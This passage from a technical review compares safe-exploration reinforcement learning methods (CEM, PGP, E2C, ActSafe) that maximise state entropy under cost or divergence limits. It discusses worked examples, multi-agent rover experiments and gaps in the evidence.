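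The four-room building shows the effect of relaxing the limit. Suppose the reference policy spends 70% of its time in room 1 and 10% in each of the others, and apply the constraint to the state distribution without any cost for the stairwell. The best distribution is then proportional to a power of the reference distribution, and the power falls from 1 to 0 as $R$ grows:

| Limit $R$ (nats) | Share of room 1 | Share of each other room | Entropy (nats) |
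|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.940 |
| 0.116 | 0.469 | 0.177 | 1.275 |
| 0.430 or more | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.386 |

The PointMass results follow the same pattern. Wolf and colleagues used limits of 2, 20 and 200 and mapped the visits from 30 starting positions. The reference policy stayed mostly near the centre, while PGP's coverage became more even with each increase in the limit. The varied starting positions do not explain this, because the reference policy used the same ones.

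Limits of 20 and 200 nats are surprisingly high for such a small environment. An average divergence of 200 nats would require the reference model to assign a typical density of around $e^{-200}$ to the states and actions the agent visits. Gaussian models can produce such values far from their centres, but the divergence then depends mostly on how the model's tails happen to fit. The divergence could instead be a total over steps, like the entropy figure. Either way, an operator would have to find a suitable limit by trial and error, which removes one of the main advantages of a constraint over a penalty.

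A divergence limit also does not guarantee safety, even if the reference policy is safe. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time by the stairwell and 33% in each safe room. With $R=0.116$, the agent could spend almost 9% of its time by the stairwell. Someone who needs to limit hazardous steps should constrain them directly, and could use the divergence constraint as well.

### Teams with an entropy bonus

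A third line of work concerns teams of agents that already have a task. *Entropy Seeking Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) tested teams of eight rovers that must visit points of interest. A point counts only if three or four rovers, depending on the version of the task, observe it at the same time, and every collision has a cost. The method builds on MAPPO, a widely used learning algorithm for teams, and adds a multiplier for the collision limit and a bonus for unusual observations.

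Each cell groups similar observations, and a rover earns a bonus of $1/m$ for its $m$-th visit to a cell within an episode. The total for $m$ visits is therefore $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, which grows roughly as $\ln m$. In an 80-step episode with four cells, dividing the steps evenly earns 14.4, while staying in one cell earns 5.0. The bonus thus favours even coverage, although its total is not the entropy. In the rover task, the bonus also increases with the value of the point of interest, so exploration takes the task into account.

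In ten runs per method, the constrained teams earned about as much reward as ordinary MAPPO and had about half as many collisions. Since ordinary MAPPO had neither the collision limit nor the bonus, this comparison does not show which of the two reduced the collisions.

*Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) calls a later version of the method E2C and reports up to 50% less unsafe behaviour. Its own experiments compare E2C with a constrained version of MAPPO in two simpler navigation tasks, where E2C earned more reward. The reduction of up to 50% appears in the full paper, *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, where the comparison is again with unconstrained MAPPO in the rover task.

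The full paper also separates the effects of the limit and the bonus. With six rovers and a strict collision limit, constrained MAPPO without any entropy bonus had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but earned much less reward. So the limit seems to account for the safety, while the bonus helps the team learn its task despite the limit. Teams rewarded for policy entropy instead did worst. They kept exceeding the limit, so their multipliers kept growing. This is further evidence that random actions are a poor substitute for exploration, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

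Results in the other tests were similar. In navigation tasks with an opponent, some constrained agents without the observation bonus learned to stand still, which avoids collisions but fails the task. In two locomotion tasks, where two agents each control half of a simulated ant or cheetah, E2C earned more reward at lower cost than constrained MAPPO. In these tasks the bonus is only a small addition to the task reward, with a weight of 0.3.

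These experiments measured reward and cost but not coverage. They show that an observation bonus can help a constrained team, but they don't show that the team visits more of its environment. The evidence is therefore indirect for an agent that has no task yet.

### Staying safe throughout training

CEM, PGP and E2C all allow the agent to exceed its limit while it learns. *ActSafe* (2024) belongs to a family of methods that aim to keep every training episode within the limit. It learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are. It then looks for policies that lead to the most uncertain states and actions, considering only policies that it can show to be safe with high probability. Once the model predicts a region well, the agent has no reason to go back, because the aim is to learn about the environment rather than to produce a final policy that visits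 states evenly. The safety guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes that methods with such guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks. That paper also warns that ActSafe may perform poorly during exploration because it ignores the task reward then.

### The tests side by side

The table lists the continuous-control tests of maximizing entropy under constraints that we found in a literature search, which may have missed some. It omits work on randomizing a simulator's settings, mentioned by Wolf and colleagues, because the entropy in that work does not measure the spread of the agent's state visits. The first row covers all five of Yang and Spaan's environments.

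| Method and task | Size | Seeds or runs | Coverage measure | Safety measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, five tasks | 2 to 56 state variables | 10 | k-NN state entropy, with heat maps for three tasks | Unsafe steps per episode | MEPOL and two versions of SAC-λ | Only CEM combined high entropy with a final cost within the limit in all five |
| PGP, SafeCartpole | 4 state variables | 5 | State-action entropy from a density model, and swing-up | Distance outside the position limits | Tuned primal-dual | 94.49% of checkpoints within tolerance, against 53.33% |
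| PGP, PointMass | 2 state variables | – | Maps of visits | Divergence from a reference policy | The reference policy | Coverage more even as the limit rises |
| Entropy bonus and E2C, rovers | 6 to 10 rovers | 10 | None | Collisions | MAPPO, with and without a constraint | Half the cost of unconstrained MAPPO at similar reward |
| E2C, navigation with an opponent | 3 agents and 1 opponent | 10 | None | Collisions | Constrained MAPPO | Similar reward in one task, better results in two |
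| E2C, ant and cheetah | 2 agents per robot | 10 | None | Falls, or getting too close to walls or moving bombs | Constrained MAPPO | More reward and lower cost |

The most obvious gap is that no experiment has tested CEM and PGP on the same task. Each has beaten its own baselines, but they have no baseline in common, so the table doesn't show which is better. SafeCartpole would be a good first test because its four state variables are few enough to check coverage on a grid. Both methods would need the same amount of data and the same entropy objective, and the test should count undiscounted cost over the whole episode. It should also check the policy repeatedly late in training, as Wolf and colleagues did, because CEM adjusts a multiplier and might oscillate like the primal-dual baseline.

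PGP's single-agent tests use at most four state variables, whereas CEM's use up to 56. A mixture of 16 Gaussians may describe a cart and pole well enough, but it could easily miss much of the structure in 56 sensor readings. PGP's policies also have not been used to guide learning on a later task, which is where CEM has its most convincing results.

For the team methods, the easiest improvement would be to count the parts of the map that each team visits, since the simulators already track every rover's position. This would show whether the bonus increases coverage or helps in some other way. Running the same count for constrained MAPPO would also show how much the collision limit reduces exploration.
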